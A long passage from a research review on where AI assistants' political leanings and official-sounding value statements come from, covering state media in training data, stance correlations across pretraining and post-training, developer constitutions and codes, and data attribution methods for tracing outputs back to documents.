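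A writer on the blog flyingpenguin objects to treating English as a neutral baseline, arguing that the article's criteria for state influence apply equally to American national narratives in English-language sources. This is a fair objection to the comparisons, since a gap between two languages doesn't show which is closer to the truth. It is less of a problem for the relationship with press freedom, which stayed much the same when the team replaced English with Spanish or Chinese, except for Claude 3 Sonnet with Chinese as the baseline.

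The paper names two main limitations. Its methods could identify only part of the text that the Chinese state influences, so the 1.64% figure is probably too low. Also, nobody can compare a commercial model with an otherwise identical one trained without state media. The paper argues that state influence on training data is the best explanation of the six results together, but that no single study proves it.

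### Results on newer models

Companies have since retired most of the models in the article, so the team repeated several of the studies on newer ones. *Model Audit*, a page on the article's companion website, covers nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All nine gave more favourable answers in Chinese than in English about Chinese leaders and institutions.

The gap was small for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, because its English answers were already strongly favourable to China. Its Chinese answer was more favourable than its English one 59% of the time. The English answers described the political system as "whole-process people's democracy", another official phrase. A comparison between languages can therefore miss a framing that a model uses in both. Comparing languages to detect corporate boilerplate would have the same problem, because multinational companies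 translate their policies.

The relationship with press freedom also held in the newer models, according to *Cross-National Audit*, another page on the site. In both new tests, the team left out questions that a model refused to answer in either language. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, that removed a third of the questions in the 37-country test, so its results may not reflect how it usually treats those subjects.

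*Memorization Evidence* reports that newer models also completed more of the official phrases from memory. Larger models generally memorize more, but the method changed too. The researchers told the newer models to continue the text without commenting on it, let them write up to 256 tokens instead of 64, and searched the whole completion for a match. These changes make matches easier to find, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

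### Whether boilerplate meets the same conditions

Waight and colleagues expect their argument to apply to any large institution, including companies and religious denominations. They think an institution's influence will be strongest if it meets three conditions:

1. It produces a critical mass of a particular kind of content.
2. It phrases its key ideas very consistently.
3. It publishes in a language that is scarce in training data and largely confined to one country.

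English-language corporate and regulatory boilerplate partly meets the first condition. Institutional formats made up between 1.0% and 5.7% of the text in the collection that Wettig and colleagues sorted, depending on the filter, which is close to the 1.64% of Chinese pages with official wording. But boilerplate's share of the text on a given subject probably matters more. Official wording appeared on up to 24% of pages about some Chinese political subjects. Institutions may well write most of the pages about whistleblowing procedures or slavery in supply chains, but they write a tiny share of the text about honesty. So boilerplate is more likely to influence a model's answer about reporting a dishonest manager than its answer about lying to a friend.

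Boilerplate clearly meets the second condition. Like Chinese official wording, it often appears as stock sentences surrounded by different material. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, this kind of repetition made models better able to use information from their training data.

Corporate boilerplate in English does not meet the third condition. English is the best represented language in most training data, and no country or industry supplies most of it. A model trained on thousands of corporate commitments to integrity has also been trained on novels, sermons, court reports and complaints about the same companies. The same amount of boilerplate would therefore probably have less effect in English than it did in the Llama 2 experiment.

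The third condition may hold in smaller languages, where a few institutions can supply a large share of the text. Li and colleagues found that state media do so in Uyghur. Welsh is another example, since public bodies in Wales publish policies in both Welsh and English, and Welsh has far less other text online. If boilerplate does shape professed values, the effect may be easier to find in these languages than in English.

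Waight and colleagues also ran a small test outside state media, using 41 official vaccination schedules from more than 59 countries. They concluded that institutions other than state media can influence models, and that it matters whether a language is largely confined to one country. Of their tests, this is the closest to regulatory text, because health agencies publish schedules to inform people rather than to win support for a government. But a schedule is a set of facts, and a model that learns from an agency when children should be vaccinated has not necessarily learned to talk about duty or consent in the agency's terms.

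## Comparing data and models at each training stage

If a model picks up its leanings from the web, they should match the text in its pretraining data and be present before post-training begins. Researchers can check both when a developer publishes its data, by comparing the positions in the documents with those in the model's answers after each training stage. On political issues the two match closely, even in most base models. But the example conversations used in post-training lean the same way as the web, and more strongly, so the match doesn't show which is responsible. Experiments that follow models through post-training suggest that these conversations have the most influence on how an assistant answers contested questions. Some developers also use codes of conduct and similar documents in post-training, so models can learn official language at this stage as well as from the web.

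### Stance in the documents and in the model

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025, revised September 2026) compares OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, three model families with public training data. The researchers chose families whose pretraining collections don't overlap. For OLMo 3, they also had the data from two post-training stages: supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate the answers in example conversations, and preference optimization, which trains it to favour the better answer in each pair.

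The team sampled between 145,000 and 474,000 documents from each collection and had language models label them as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Another model judged whether documents supported or opposed eight policies, such as a larger welfare state or tighter limits on immigration. The stance score of a collection on a policy is:

(S − O) ÷ (S + O)

S is the number of documents that support the policy and O is the number that oppose it. The score is 1 if every document that takes a position supports the policy and −1 if every one opposes it. In The Pile, the dataset used to train Pythia, 1,061 of the sampled documents supported stronger environmental protection and 313 opposed it, for a score of 0.54.

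To score the models on the same scale, the team used 239 statements from websites that help voters in seven European countries choose a party. One statement proposes free childcare for all parents at least three days a week. Each model responded to every statement 2,160 times, in 72 forms, because models often change their answers when the wording changes.

Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every collection. The ratio was between 1.66 and 2.55 in the pretraining data, 6.28 in OLMo 3's supervised conversations and 4.46 in its preference data. The models' answers mostly leaned left too, and their scores rose and fell across the eight policies much as the scores of their training data did:

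| Model | Training data | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, base model | Main pretraining data | 0.92 | 0.62 to 0.99 |
| OLMo 3, base model | Data from the last part of pretraining | 0.91 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
| OLMo 3 after supervised fine-tuning | Example conversations | 0.96 | 0.80 to 0.99 |
| OLMo 3 after preference optimization | Pairs of answers | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
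| Falcon 2 | RefinedWeb | 0.88 | 0.46 to 0.98 |
| Pythia | The Pile | 0.66 | −0.09 to 0.93 |

The average correlation across seven pairs was 0.88, but five of those pairs come from OLMo 3, including one for its final version. The result for Pythia isn't statistically significant, partly because Pythia gave many unusable answers.

OLMo 3's base model already leaned in the same direction as the finished assistant, and post-training mainly changed how strongly it leaned. Ceron and colleagues take this as a sign that the match between data and model is in place by the end of pretraining, but they say their correlations don't establish that changing the data would change the model.

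### Why a high correlation is weak evidence here

Each correlation rests on only eight data points, one per policy, which is why the confidence intervals are so wide. The eight points aren't really independent either. A collection that leans left will tend to score above zero on policies the left supports and below zero on policies the right supports. These are the scores for two of the collections, worked out from the document counts that Ceron and colleagues published:

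| Policy | Side that usually supports it | The Pile | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental protection | Left | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Liberal society, such as minority rights | Left | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Larger welfare state | Left | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Open foreign policy | Left | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Limits on migration | Right | −0.07 | −0.09 |
| Law and order | Right | −0.16 | −0.13 |
| Free-market economic policy | Right | −0.47 | −0.49 |
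| Spending restraint | Right | −0.47 | −0.41 |

A hypothetical model that took the left-wing side of all eight policies at full strength would score 1 on the first four and −1 on the others. Its correlation with RefinedWeb would be 0.91, slightly higher than that of Falcon 2, which was trained on RefinedWeb. So a correlation of about 0.9 may mean little more than that the model and the data both lean left.

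The RefinedWeb and The Pile columns are also nearly identical, with a correlation of 0.997. The four pretraining collections correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, so a model that matches one must also match the others. Given Falcon 2's correlation of 0.88 with RefinedWeb, its correlation with The Pile, which it wasn't trained on, has to be between about 0.84 and 0.91. The method therefore can't identify which collection a model learned from, let alone which documents.

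This problem would be just as serious for institutional boilerplate. Most web collections contain similar privacy policies and ethics pages, so a model with an official tone would match all of those collections. A stance score also counts 100 copies of one policy the same as 100 separate essays that take the same position. Even a perfect match therefore wouldn't separate the effect of repetition from the effect of common opinion.

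### Court cases, and a second look at C4

Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, used more data points and added a comparison with the public. They took 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion and voting rights. An earlier survey had asked at least 1,500 people whether they agreed with the Court on these cases, and eight models answered the same questions 30 times each. To measure how far the training data supported each ruling, the team searched five public collections for documents that mentioned the case or its subject, and had Llama 3 70B rate each document's support from 1 to 5.

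Two assistant versions of an earlier OLMo model correlated with Dolma, their pretraining collection, at 0.57 and 0.63. Neither correlated significantly with the views of the public as a whole, of Republicans, or of Democrats. In a further test, both models and GPT-4o were significantly closer to three of the collections than to the survey groups. These results make it less likely that the models simply express what most Americans think.

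But similar collections are again a problem. Six of the eight models correlated with Dolma, including GPT-4o and Google's Gemma, whose training data is secret. BLOOMZ, a multilingual model, correlated with neither of the public collections closest to its own training data. The measurements may also be biased towards this result, because Llama 3 judged the documents, while the survey recorded people's views directly. Any habits Llama 3 shares with other models could make the collections look more like the models than they are. In a check on 60 documents, Llama's ratings correlated with a human annotator's at 0.68, which leaves room for such an effect.

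Xu and colleagues also looked for a link with post-training data and found none. This is weak evidence against a link, because the conversation data had relevant documents for only 15 of the 32 cases, and the preference data for only 10. A model can also learn a general way of answering from conversations that never mention the Supreme Court.

*From Data to Model in Bias* (You, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined 15 political topics in Google's C4 collection. It found a clear progressive lean on gender equality, LGBTQ rights and abortion, but fairly balanced text on economic topics. In The Pile and RefinedWeb, by contrast, documents opposing free-market policies outnumbered supporting ones by almost three to one. The collections may differ in content, or the two teams may have defined economic topics differently. Either way, the overall leftward lean seems better supported than the score on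 any single issue.

None of these studies separated institutional text from other text. A company's sustainability page would probably count as support for environmental protection, and its diversity policy as support for a liberal society, so boilerplate may contribute to the leftward lean. But campaigners, journalists and academics also write a lot about these subjects.

### Following a model through post-training

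The stance of OLMo 3's supervised conversations is more lopsided than that of any web collection, and their subject matter may help explain this. Ceron and colleagues grouped the political documents by topic. One topic that is common in the conversations, but not among the most common in OLMo 3's pretraining data, has "stereotypes", "inclusive", "diversity", "harmful" and "respect" among its top words. These words are more typical of an equal opportunities policy than of a party manifesto, so some of the left-leaning documents may be careful answers to offensive requests, written in the language of human resources departments.

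Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tested directly how much such conversations matter. They post-trained four base models, two from Meta's Llama 3 family and two from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, and saved copies at regular intervals. Each copy answered 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether a country should stop immigration. GPT-4o estimated how likely each answer was to be supportive, neutral or opposed.

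The team compared two sets of conversations, neither designed to teach values. WildChat contains real people's chats with GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, and Alpaca consists of tasks and answers that a language model generated. Training on WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's average probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first 9% of training. Training on Alpaca barely changed that probability but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 15 points. The models had picked up the balance of their examples, in which 72% of the relevant WildChat conversations were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive.

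This is strong evidence for the rival explanation, that an official tone comes from post-training. Other companies' models picked up the careful neutrality of one company's chatbot through ordinary chats, though no one set out to copy it. But neutrality is only part of what makes an answer sound official. A model can decline to take sides in the language of stakeholders and compliance, or in the language of a thoughtful friend, and this test would give both the same score.

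Bhatia and colleagues report that preference optimization then changed little, because the better and worse answers in standard datasets differ more in style than in values. This slightly overstates their results, since one method raised support on climate change by 27 points and another by 20, although the changes on abortion were small. When the team built pairs of answers that took opposite sides, direct preference optimization, a common method, moved the models substantially, and furthest towards positions they already held.

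The finding about style is relevant to official language, which is partly a style. Preference optimization could make an assistant sound more like an institution without changing its positions, and a study of stance would miss this.

### Majorities grow during post-training

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, measured the effect of making one view more common than another in the training examples. They took survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. They built 11 training sets in which one group's answers made up from 0% to 100% of the examples, in steps of 10 percentage points, and used them to train three base models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters.

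The agreement score is the share of questions on which the model sides with the first group, among those where it sides with either group. A model that simply reflected its training set would score 0.7 when the first group supplied 70% of the answers. On reworded versions of the training questions, the models typically favoured the majority more strongly than the training data did. On questions they hadn't trained on, they still moved towards the majority view, but less, and the effect levelled off once one side had more than about 70% of the examples. When the models reasoned before answering, their scores stayed close to the shares in the training data.

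These results suggest that post-training can make minority views rarer in a model's answers than in the data. If 70% of example answers about honesty mentioned trust and accountability, an assistant might mention them nearly every time. However, the team tested choices between fixed options, and the effect may differ for word choice.

The order of training stages also mattered. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a balanced set could remove a preference, however strong. Direct preference optimization left much of the preference in place, and cancelling a strong one took a clear majority of opposing examples. For some starting points, no mix of data could restore balance when the training sequence included reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own answers.

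Liu and colleagues also found that preferences pass from one model to another through distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's answers. This happened even when the training material contained no explicit opinion questions. Distillation is common, so several companies' assistants could share an official manner because they learned from the same few models, regardless of which web pages they were trained on.

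To find out which stage matters in a commercial model, Google DeepMind researchers applied supervised fine-tuning alone to a version of Gemini that had only been through pretraining (*SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, 2026). Most of the safety-related traits they studied seemed to come from these two stages combined, not from later ones such as reinforcement learning. The researchers were careful not to extend the claim to other model families.

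The same team's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* reports that deleting the conversations that display a trait is often a surprisingly ineffective way to remove it. So even if supervised fine-tuning produces the official tone, deleting every official-sounding answer might not remove the tone.

### Codes and constitutions as training material

Some developers deliberately use institutional documents in post-training. The best-known early case is the constitution Anthropic published for Claude in May 2023. It was a list of short principles, some based on the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights and some on Apple's terms of service. One principle based on the Declaration was to choose the answer that most supports freedom, equality and a sense of brotherhood. Another, based on Apple's terms, was to choose the answer with the least private information about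 other people.

To train on these principles, a model compared two answers and chose the one that better fitted a principle, and those choices became preference data. The model was not learning to predict the principles' text, as it would in pretraining. Training instead favored some of the answers it could already write over others. An assistant could learn to respect privacy this way without adopting Apple's legal language. It could also come to sound more official if official-sounding answers were chosen more often. Anthropic also noticed that its models tended to become judgmental, and added principles against preachy or condescending answers.

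In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the list with a much longer document, written to Claude, that explains the reasons behind its values and generally prefers judgement to fixed rules. It warns against training a model to always recommend professional help, even when that doesn't serve the person asking, because the model might conclude that it cares more about covering itself than about the person's needs. Critics often make the same complaint about corporate policies. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave and includes sample answers. The first version, published in May 2024, asked for refusals that are brief and never preachy. So developers' written values can also push a model away from the institutional manner.

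Other projects stay closer to the original documents. Many governments have endorsed the AI principles of the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. In the OECD's *Trustworthy AI for the enterprise*, a developer at AI21, which builds models for businesses, explains how the company turned these principles into a code of conduct with 60 rules. The principle "Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being" became instructions such as refusing to write content that challenges a person's right to work. Testers wrote 1,000 prompts for each rule to try to make the model break it. The next round of training used answers that followed the rules as positive examples and violations as negative ones.

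One of the approved answers shows how official language can enter this way. A tester asked the model how it might manipulate people to prove its superiority. The model declined and added that "AI should be used ethically and responsibly", a sentence that would fit on almost any company's AI ethics page. The answer scored 1 on a scale where 0 is best, and nothing in the scoring discouraged that sentence.

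Mittal, Nagaralu and Dandapat of Microsoft built training data around organizational values in *PROTECT* (2025). They asked GPT-4 to derive values from established psychological lists, the settings of a Microsoft product for enforcing data policies, and the model's general knowledge. They merged the results into 21 values, including integrity, compliance, accountability and transparency. They then used language models to help produce 15,000 training scenarios and 3,200 test scenarios, each with one answer that follows the chosen values and one that violates them.

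The definitions are a clear example of institutional framing. Integrity includes honesty, which is presented as valuable because it "promotes trust and security compliance". Empathy promotes "a positive organizational culture", and calmness helps manage security. A model trained on these examples could learn to be honest and kind, and to justify both by their benefits to an employer. Mittal and colleagues fine-tuned three open models on the data, mainly to test whether the models could recognize the values and write matching answers. Their work shows that such training is possible, but it isn't evidence that the well-known chatbots got their manner from similar training.

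### What the assistant inherits from the base model

Post-training has to work with what the base model already contains. To investigate this, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, told three open models to play 275 characters, from a consultant to a ghost, and recorded the average pattern of internal activity for each. The biggest difference among the patterns was between evaluators, reviewers and consultants at one end and bards, hermits and tricksters at the other. The models' default assistant persona was close to the consultants' end.

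The team then defined a direction, the Assistant Axis, by subtracting the average pattern of all the characters from the pattern of the default assistant. Adding this direction to a model's internal activity as it writes makes the model more like the default assistant, while subtracting it makes the model take on other identities more readily.

To test what the direction means before post-training, Lu and colleagues took it from two finished assistants and added it to the matching base models, which then completed openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". With the direction added, the completions more often described supportive and professional roles, such as therapists and consultants, and less often a spiritual or religious purpose. They also more often described the speaker as friendly, kind or helpful. Lu and colleagues conclude that the default persona comes mainly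 from helpful human characters already in the base model, and that post-training adds further associations, such as being an AI.

This suggests that the two explanations are compatible. Pretraining supplies a range of voices, and post-training selects one that resembles a helpful professional. Professionals write and quote a great deal of institutional prose, so a model that adopts their voice may also adopt some of their vocabulary.

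The link from consultants to codes of conduct is a guess, however, because the experiment didn't measure compliance language. A therapist talks about right and wrong quite differently from a whistleblowing policy, and the increase in words like "kind" and "friendly" suggests the model sounds more like the therapist. The researchers also chose the direction from finished assistants, so the result describes what that direction does when applied to a base model. Without it, a base model may rarely write in that voice.

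Lu and colleagues found that models stayed in their default persona when users asked for practical help, but could leave it during a conversation when users made emotional disclosures or pressed them to reflect on their own nature. Boilerplate may therefore not always have the most influence when people ask a model about itself. A single question about its values may well get an answer in the professional voice, but a user who keeps pressing for what the model "really" thinks may get a less official one.

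### How far the stages can be told apart

The direction of an assistant's political positions is usually visible in the base model, and the example conversations have a large effect on how strongly the assistant expresses them. The evidence suggests that official-sounding values come more from post-training. Arora and colleagues' results on transparency and accountability are consistent with this, and Bhatia's team was able to give one base model two different profiles by training it on two sets of chats.

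Experiments like Bhatia's help explain why assistants differ, but the question about boilerplate is mostly what they have in common. Llama and Qwen models both became more neutral after training on WildChat, which suggests that differences in their pretraining mattered little. However, both were pretrained on much the same web text. If boilerplate made all base models equally likely to sound official, comparing them with each other would not reveal its effect.

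The training stages also influence each other. GPT-3.5 wrote the answers in WildChat and GPT-4 drafted the values in PROTECT, and both models had learned from the web first. Tracing an assistant's phrase to an example conversation therefore leaves open where the model that wrote the conversation got it. The values a developer wants a model to show in chats can also shape the documents used earlier in training. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic Document Finetuning for Instilling Positive Traits* trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents describing the values it was meant to have, and then on chats that displayed those values. In such a model, a value that seems to come from general training text may come from documents its developer wrote to instill it.

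The clearest test would be to repeat Tice and colleagues' experiment, using ordinary corporate policies as the added documents and giving every version the same post-training. This would show how much of an assistant's official manner was there before post-training.

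## Data attribution: tracing value statements back to documents

Data attribution traces a model's output back to the training documents responsible for it. In principle, it could show directly whether a chatbot's statements about integrity and accountability come from codes of conduct, but no published study appears to have tried this. The standard methods would also tend to miss boilerplate, because they estimate the effect of removing a single document from the training data, which is close to zero when hundreds of other documents contain the same sentence.

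### Matching the wording of an answer

The simplest approach is to search the training data for the words of the answer. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that does this for the OLMo models. It searches all 4.6 trillion tokens of their training data and takes about four and a half seconds for a typical answer. It works in five steps:

1. Find every stretch of the answer that appears word for word in the training data. A stretch can't run past the end of a sentence or line, and the tool ignores any stretch that sits inside a longer match.
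2. Keep the stretches least likely to occur by chance, judging by their length and how rare their words are. The limit is about one stretch for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. Fetch up to 10 documents that contain each stretch, choosing at random if there are more.
4. Merge overlapping stretches, and merge excerpts from the same document.
5. Rank the documents with BM25, a standard keyword-search formula that favours documents sharing words with the question and answer, especially rare words.

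The tool works better for stock sentences than for stock vocabulary. If a chatbot promised "the highest possible standards of honesty, openness and accountability", the tool would probably find a council's whistleblowing policy. But an answer that repeatedly mentions transparency and stakeholders might share no long stretch of text with any policy. The tool also shows at most 10 documents, so a sentence with 11 copies looks the same as one with 11,000, although the index behind the tool can count them.

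Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn users not to treat the matching documents as causes of the answer. The search doesn't use the model, so it would return the same documents if a person had typed the answer. The model may have learned the sentence from a different copy, or put it together from common phrases. A document can also influence an answer without sharing any of its wording.

*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) seems to be the closest anyone has come to attributing professed values. It applies this kind of search to 26,382 English answers in which OLMo 2 32B reasoned about moral questions, such as whether an excuse was reasonable. About 3.1% of the tokens overlapped with matching passages, and of those, 86% were in the model's intermediate reasoning and about 1% in its decisions. Answers that agreed with human judgements overlapped about as much as answers that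 didn't. The paper concludes that the model mostly generalizes from its training data and rarely recites it.

That conclusion is reasonable for whole moral judgements, but the 3.1% is weak evidence about boilerplate because it counts only the stretches that the tool keeps. The team also set a frequency cap of 10,000, which may have excluded the most heavily repeated phrases. They sorted the matching text into repeats of the question, formatting phrases, terms from moral philosophy and everything else, so any institutional wording would be under "everything else". They recorded each match's source, so someone could sort the matches again with institutional text as a category.

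One of their results supports the rival explanation, that official language comes from post-training. Post-training data supplied 2.8% of the matching documents for English answers but makes up only about 0.05% of the documents in the index, by Liu, Blanton and colleagues' count. It therefore appeared over 50 times as often as its share of the index would predict. Part of the reason may be that post-training examples are laid out like the answers, with explanations and numbered steps.

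### Estimating what a document caused

To find out what a document caused, we could train the model again without it and compare the answers. That takes one training run per document. Influence functions estimate the result from the finished model instead:

change in loss on the answer ≈ (1/N) × g(answer)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × g(document)

- g(answer), the query gradient, lists how much the loss on the answer would change if each of the model's parameters rose slightly.
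- g(document) is the same kind of list for the training document.
- H, the Hessian, describes how the training loss curves around the model's final parameters. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, converts the document's pull on the parameters into an estimate of how far they would move without it. They move furthest in directions where the other documents hold them only loosely.
- N is the number of documents in the training data.

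The raised T means we multiply the lists entry by entry and add the results to get a single number. If that number is positive, the answer would be less likely without the document.

This calculation approximates the effect of removing a document by working out the effect of a tiny change in its weight and extrapolating linearly to full removal. It also assumes that training reached a true minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with large models. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual fixes change what the formula estimates.

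The Hessian is also far too large to compute. For a model with a billion parameters, it would have a billion billion entries. A common shortcut, EK-FAC, treats the model's layers as independent and approximates each layer's part of the Hessian separately. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used EK-FAC on models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Even with this shortcut, scoring all the pretraining data for one question would have taken about as much compute as pretraining, so they scored a sample of 5 million documents.

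*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) gets around this by compressing each document's gradient to about 65,000 numbers and storing it for reuse. Its method, TrackStar, scored all 365 million passages of C4 for an 8-billion-parameter model.

### Why copies hide one another

Suppose a phrase has k copies in the training data and competing phrases have 100 copies in total. Under the copy-weighted loss, an ideal predictor gives the phrase a probability of k/(k + 100), which is 0.5 when k is 100. Removing one copy then lowers the probability by 0.0025, while removing all of them lowers it by 0.5. A unique document that raises the probability by 0.01 would therefore rank above each copy, although the copies together have 50 times its effect.

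| Copies of the phrase | Its probability | Drop if one copy goes | That drop times the number of copies | Drop if every copy goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.0083 | 0.083 | 0.091 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.0025 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.00008 | 0.083 | 0.91 |

Adding up the individual scores doesn't solve the problem. With 1,000 copies, the sum is about an eleventh of the real effect. It is also smaller than the sum for 100 copies, so a ranking based on sums would put the more heavily repeated phrase lower.

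An experiment with images suggests that better approximations wouldn't help. In *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022), researchers put 20 "poisoned" images into an image classifier's training data. Influence functions ranked only two of them in the top 190. The researchers then retrained the classifier without individual images to measure each one's effect directly instead of estimating it. Many of the poisoned images still had nearly as little effect as ordinary ones.

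Repetition causes similar trouble in language models. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, such as the output of a made-up function, so that only the study's own documents could have taught it those facts. When each fact had one document, the attribution method TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time. When each fact had 50 differently worded documents, TRAK found fewer than 10% of them. Another attribution method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. BM25, a keyword search method, did well throughout because the invented names made the documents easy to find.

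Yu and colleagues traced part of the problem to how these methods score a document. The evidence for a fact is usually in a few tokens, so averaging over the whole document dilutes it. Tokens the model already predicts confidently also have tiny gradients, so they add almost nothing to the score. Both problems apply to boilerplate. A stock promise is often one sentence on a page about something else, and a model that has memorized it will have almost no gradient on most of its words. The standard score could therefore be lowest for the sentences the model has learned best.

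One solution is to replace the usual loss, −log p, with −log(p/(1 − p)), whose gradient doesn't shrink as the model becomes confident, and to count only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. With both changes, the share of correct documents found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points. Attempts to trace boilerplate should probably use both.

### Scoring copies as a group

Attribution methods can account for copies by estimating the effect of removing all of them at once. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey by Hammoudeh and Lowd, notes that related training examples usually influence a prediction as a group, with a total effect much larger than the sum of their individual effects.

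Summed scores can still be useful for some groups. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, found that the predicted effects of removing many kinds of groups correlated well with the actual effects, even when the predicted sizes were badly wrong. They also showed mathematically that this correlation need not hold in general, and we would expect it to fail for exact copies.

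*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adds a second term to the formula. The term measures how similarly the two examples in each pair within the group affect the answer. Near-copies affect it almost identically, so the term is large for a group of them. The team tested the formula on six combinations of dataset and small model by removing groups of similar examples and retraining. In every case, the new scores matched the true ranking of the groups better than the standard scores did, raising the rank correlation by up to 0.67.

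They also used the scores to choose 5% of a pool of about 270,000 examples for fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B. Choosing the examples with the highest individual scores gave an average of 57.3 on seven tasks, worse than the 63.0 from choosing at random, apparently because the chosen examples were too similar. Adding the extra term raised the average to 66.9.

To compute a group score, someone first has to decide which text belongs in the group, and adapted policies have no clear boundary. If two councils' pages share only an opening paragraph, that paragraph belongs in the group, but the rest of each page may not. The new formula is also still an estimate based on small changes, so in the example with 100 copies, even an exact second-order correction would predict a drop of 0.375 instead of 0.5.

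The only certain check is to retrain the model without the group of documents, which takes at least one training run per group. That would be very expensive with models as large as Tice and colleagues', but Sindlinger and colleagues used much smaller models, and all their experiments together took 1,730 hours of chip time.

### How the methods do when tested

Roger Grosse and colleagues first applied influence functions to large language models in 2023, on models with up to about 50 billion parameters. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, Grosse's team observed that the surface features of a text affected its influence score more than its meaning did. Ruis and colleagues emphasize another of the team's findings, that larger models relied on documents with a more abstract connection to the output. Both findings could be true if surface features matter less as models grow. If they still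 matter in current models, official documents will score highly for an official-sounding answer whether or not the model got its values from them.

Ruis and colleagues compared 40 factual questions with 40 mathematical ones for each model. For factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. For mathematical questions, it almost never did. A document that influenced one mathematical problem tended to influence others of the same type, often because it showed how to do the calculation.

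It is unclear which of these patterns a statement of values would follow. The model could recall "We value integrity" as it would a fact, in which case a few documents might stand out as influential. I suspect that explaining why honesty matters is more like a procedure, with many documents each contributing a little. Researchers could check this by testing whether the documents that influence the model's answer to one question about values also influence its answers to others.

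Plain keyword search has often matched or beaten these methods. Chang and colleagues found that BM25, a keyword search method, was better at finding passages that state a fact, while TrackStar was better at finding passages that change the model's answer. They measured this change by training the model for one extra step on a passage and checking whether the answer became more likely. Many of the influential passages didn't state the fact, and seemed to work by making a common name or type of answer more likely.

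*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) reports a worse result for TrackStar. The team used a similar test on small models but counted changes in either direction. For a model trained on Wikipedia abstracts, a training step on BM25's top 10 passages changed the probability of the generated text by an average of 57%. TrackStar's passages changed it by 9%, about the same as random passages. However, the team left out the part of TrackStar that adapts to the query, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

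They also trained a model on literary texts, where style mattered more. On these texts, BM25 fell well behind the team's own method, which nudges the model towards and away from the generated text and checks which training passages it then predicts differently. The measured effect of the passages this method selected grew from 98% with one passage to 471% with 20, which suggests that many passages contribute to a style. An official tone is also a style, so it probably comes from many passages too.

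Sindlinger and colleagues ran the most careful test. They found every sentence they could with a particular property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact, and trained one model with those sentences and another without them. For test cases that only the model trained with them got right, they checked whether influence functions pointed to those sentences. To isolate the property, they subtracted each sentence's influence on a wrong version of the test sentence from its influence on the correct one.

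On average, sentences with the property scored higher than other sentences. But the share of the top 10 that had the property varied widely, even with the best method for each case:

| Property | Highest share of the top 10 with the property |
|---|---|
| "There are few cars" (not "there are all cars") | 86% |
| Word order in questions, and words like "anymore" that need a negative | 51% |
| "The boy hurt himself" (not "herself") | 30% |
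| Facts, model trained on public-domain and openly licensed text | 35% |
| Facts, model trained on Wikipedia | 26% |

Most of the other grammatical examples were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee", for instance, could help a model learn to write "the boy hurt himself". For facts, most of the top sentences mentioned only half of the fact, such as Paris without France. Influence scores for a value statement might similarly pick out pages that mention honesty or companies without making any commitment.

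Toxic language is a test case closer to values. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty et al., 2026) describes an earlier experiment that ranked documents by their influence on a small model's toxic output. Removing the top 10% of documents cut toxicity by at most 10%. Suppressing the most influential tokens during training, about 2% of the total, cut it by a factor of 4 to 10. Scoring whole documents had mixed toxic passages with the harmless text around them. A study of boilerplate would face the same problem, so it should score passages instead of whole documents.

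### Tracing a trait instead of one answer

Influence functions trace a single string of words back to training examples, but to study boilerplate we need to trace a general way of talking. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) replace the query gradient with the gradient of a trait. They find a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to the trait, then estimate how much each training example pushes the model along it.

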